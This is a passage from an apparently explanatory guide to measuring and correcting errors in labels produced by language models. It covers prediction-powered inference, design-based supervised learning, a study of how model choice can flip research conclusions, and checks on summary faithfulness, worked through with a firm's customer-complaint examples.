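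Sometimes the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made a similar point, and measured a specificity of 96.8%. Any raw share below the false-positive rate of 3.2% would therefore give a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. But that specificity rests on 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the real cut-off could be from about 1% to 9%. If a classifier flags nothing, no correction can recover the true share, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) found with an automatic judge of customer transactions that missed most of the failures.

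The easiest mistake is to reuse old error rates. Suppose the firm launches a product whose customers write more sarcastically, and specificity falls to 85% while the share of complaints stays at 10%. The model now flags 22.5% of messages, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives 15.6%. Managers would think complaints had risen by half when their share had not changed. Fiedler shows the same problem in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. One automatic judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. If the same error rates were used to correct both models' results, the comparison could rank the wrong model higher, with apparent confidence.

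### Errors related to the thing under study

The firm often wants to compare groups as well as count complaints. Suppose it has 5,000 emails and 5,000 messages from its app, and 10% of each are complaints. The model's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 98% for emails but 94% for the app, where people write more bluntly. The model flags 10.8% of emails and 14.4% of app messages.

A logistic regression on these labels would show the odds of a complaint as 39% higher in the app, and the result would be statistically significant by a wide margin, even though the model's overall accuracy is 95.4%. More messages would only make the firm more certain of a difference that doesn't exist. If the error rates had been the same in both groups, there would have been no false difference, but any real difference would have shrunk in proportion to J.

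Yue and Vance found that models over-flag comments containing "you", which would distort any comparison between groups that use the word at different rates. Camuffo and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ludwig and colleagues showing that even labels with 95% accuracy can bias a regression by any amount if the errors are related to the variables in it. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

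### Prediction-powered inference

Two methods repair such estimates with a random sample of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average and subtract its average error. Let *f* be the model's label (1 for "complaint", 0 for "other") and *y* the human one, with *n* messages that staff have labelled and *N* that they haven't. The estimate is

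$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

If the model flags 18% of the unlabelled messages, and in the labelled sample it flags 18% where staff find 10%, the average error is 8 points and the estimate is 10%. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of the model's errors and of its labels. Since *N* is large, the first term matters most, and a model with few errors gives a narrow interval.

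The gain over using only the 500 human labels depends a lot on the model. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for a true share of 10% and a sensitivity of 90%.

| Method, with 500 labelled messages | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 2.1 | 1.3 |

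With the better model, 500 human labels give the firm an estimate as precise as about 1,900 would alone. With the weaker one, adding the 9,500 model labels makes the estimate slightly worse than ignoring them. The sensible default is the refinement from *PPI++* (2023) used in the last row, which weights the model's labels by how useful they prove to be, down to zero for a useless model.

In large samples, the method's 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, with no assumption about how the model works or where it errs. The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the same messages as the rest, and the model must not have learned from it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that using the labelled texts as examples in the prompt counts as learning from them.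 The method also works for medians and regression coefficients.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues designed their method for regressions in which the text label is the outcome, such as whether app customers complain more. They replace each label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat g_i)$$

Here *ĝ* is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and anything else known about the message. *R* is 1 if staff labelled the message and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the firm selected it for labelling. To avoid overfitting, the method splits the messages into groups and makes each group's predictions from labelled messages in the other groups.

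Suppose the firm selects 5% of its messages for staff to label, and *ĝ* is 0.8 for a message that isn't a complaint. If staff don't label it, the corrected value is 0.8. If they do, it is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. Neither value makes sense as a label, but their weighted average is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0, which is the correct label. The regression then uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

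The method requires only that the firm knows π, the probability that a message is chosen for human labelling, for every message, and that π is never zero. The firm can therefore sample flagged messages, or messages from the app, at a higher rate, as long as it records the probabilities. In large samples, the coefficients converge on those the firm would get if people labelled every message, and the confidence intervals are valid, even if the model's labels are badly biased.

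In one test, Egami and colleagues estimated how common misinformation was in a set of texts, using an open-weight model that labelled 77.6% of them correctly. Without correction, the estimate was off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 0.6% of the time. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels raised that to 96.2%. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. For toxic comments, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the corrected estimate was only slightly more accurate than the human labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

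Both methods would correct the monthly count but leave the wrong labels in the database. Camuffo and colleagues advise against leaving labelling to a model at all when a decision about an individual needs human accountability, as in hiring or diagnosis. Both methods also treat the human labels as the truth, so careless labelling by staff would bias the result.

### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels with several prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and compared the conclusions.

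| Source of the labels | Overall risk | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 30% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for cases where human labels showed no significant effect and one for cases where they did. A false-effect rate of 26% is about five times the rate expected from a 5% significance test. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by at least 40% on average.

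A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. With about 90 or more combinations to choose from, some using very weak models, at least one produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and at least one reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still find a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

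High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, labels with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 93% still had a risk of 50%. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%. A second team of human coders would also push some of those results across the threshold, so some of the risk is not specific to language models. The study tested models that are now old, and it included no base versions, so it can't show whether preference training contributed. The researchers also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

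Their results on corrections are less encouraging than the theory. Mixing some human labels into the model's labels without a correction left the rate of false effects at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced that rate, and a related method that sends experts the texts most likely to be mislabelled brought it down to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the rate of missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels without the model had an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used the model.

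This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which cover the validity of the intervals, not their width. Labels with many errors can add more noise than information, as the weaker model in the margin-of-error table shows. The low rate of false effects from 100 human labels, around 10%, also needs careful interpretation, because such a small sample rarely yields a significant effect of any kind. Random labels produced few false effects for the same reason.

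Few researchers seem to take these precautions. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 paid no attention to validating the model. Like Camuffo and colleagues, they advise choosing models and prompts in advance. They also recommend reporting every combination tried.

### Hired coders and small classifiers

Much of the enthusiasm for labelling with language models rests on comparisons with people. Camuffo and colleagues cite studies by Gilardi and colleagues, Törnberg, and Rathje and colleagues in which models matched or beat crowd workers or expert coders on many tasks, at far lower cost. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models should do at least as well. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labelling with a model is about 15 times faster than human review, costs less than a tenth as much, and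 produces decisions of similar quality. Before using a model for a policy, Pinterest compares its decisions with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and it keeps checking the model afterwards.

Labels from a model that is more accurate than crowd workers may still need correction, because the model's errors can be related to the variable under study. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions, so agreement between human coders isn't a guide either. Fang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how closely the model must match the human labels for the planned analysis, so that researchers don't lower the standard to whatever the model achieves.

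The firm could also train a small classifier on its own labelled messages. It would learn the firm's definition of a complaint from examples, whereas a chat model has only the prompt. Yaldiz and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which needed just 500 examples, show how much this can improve accuracy and calibration. Even without training examples from the task, a specialised model can do better than a chat model of similar size. In *BTZSC* (2026), the best chat model, with 12 billion parameters, scored about 5 F1 points below an 8-billion-parameter model built to score how well two texts match. Large commercial models might close that gap, so the result is mainly a reason to test a small model before paying for a big one.

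A small fine-tuned classifier and a chat model can also work together. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small classifier labelled survey responses and passed only those with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. This reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on every response. The design doesn't depend on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) refines the rule by calibrating both models and using the larger one only where its confidence is much higher than the smaller one's. The larger model adds little on cases that are hard for both, so the firm might as well send those straight to staff.

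A firm with 10,000 messages a month could reasonably label a random sample of 1,000, train a small classifier on half of them, and compare it with the chat model on the other half. The firm would need the second half anyway to set a threshold and correct the count.

### Checking summaries

The firm has to check its summaries against the source in both directions. A reviewer should list the important facts in the message before reading the summary, then check that the summary includes each one, because reading a fluent summary first makes missing facts easy to forget. The reviewer should also look up each of the summary's claims in the message. A script can help by flagging any figure in the summary that isn't in the message.

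The sample needs to be random here too. If staff check 200 summaries and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If another model does the checking, its count needs the same correction as any other classifier's. Suppose it catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If it flags 12% of all summaries, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 9%. Staff should measure the checking model's error rates separately on messages with surprising claims, because what it learned in training can lead to errors there.

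Random samples contain few surprising claims, so the firm can also test the model on paired documents. It takes a real message that reads "the kettle leaked, and the shop refunded me", makes a copy in which the shop refused a refund, and has the model summarise both. The summaries should differ on the refund. If neither mentions it, the model has left it out, and if both report that the shop gave one, the model has overridden what the copy says. Other pairs can compare an ordinary claim with an unlikely one, such as a kettle that leaked and a kettle that exploded, to measure a FaithGap on the firm's own kind of text. Since the rest of the message is identical, a consistent difference over 100 such pairs must come from the claim.

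### When a classifier reads only the summary

Firms may summarise long documents first and then classify the summaries. Suppose a customer writes three cheerful paragraphs about a new kettle and adds that the lid melted. The summary is "The customer is delighted with the kettle and the quick delivery." A classifier given only this summary will choose "other" with high confidence, because that is the right label for the summary, so a confidence threshold won't catch the error.

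If summaries preserve the complaint in 90% of the messages that contain one, and the classifier recognises 90% of the complaints it sees, the pipeline finds 81% of complaints. If the classifier also wrongly flags a tenth of the summaries that have lost their complaint, that adds 1%, for a sensitivity of 82%. A firm that tests the classifier on summaries, with human labels also based on the summaries, would measure 90% and miss the complaints lost in summarising. If 10% of messages contain a complaint, its corrected estimate would be 9%. Correcting with the whole pipeline's error rates gives 10%. The people who label the test cases therefore have to read the original messages.

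The loss may also differ between customers. Longer messages give a summariser more to leave out, so customers who write at length would seem to complain less. This error is related to the variable under study, and testing the classifier alone can't detect it.

The firm's own pipeline avoids this problem by labelling the full messages before summarising the complaints, but labelling errors then affect which messages get summarised. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, managers would get 1,800 summaries, half of them about messages that aren't complaints, and would never see 100 real complaints. If a document is too long to classify whole, the firm can split it into pieces and label each one. It then has to watch for false alarms, because if one flagged piece is enough to flag a document, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of pieces will flag about 18% of ten-piece documents that contain no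 complaint.
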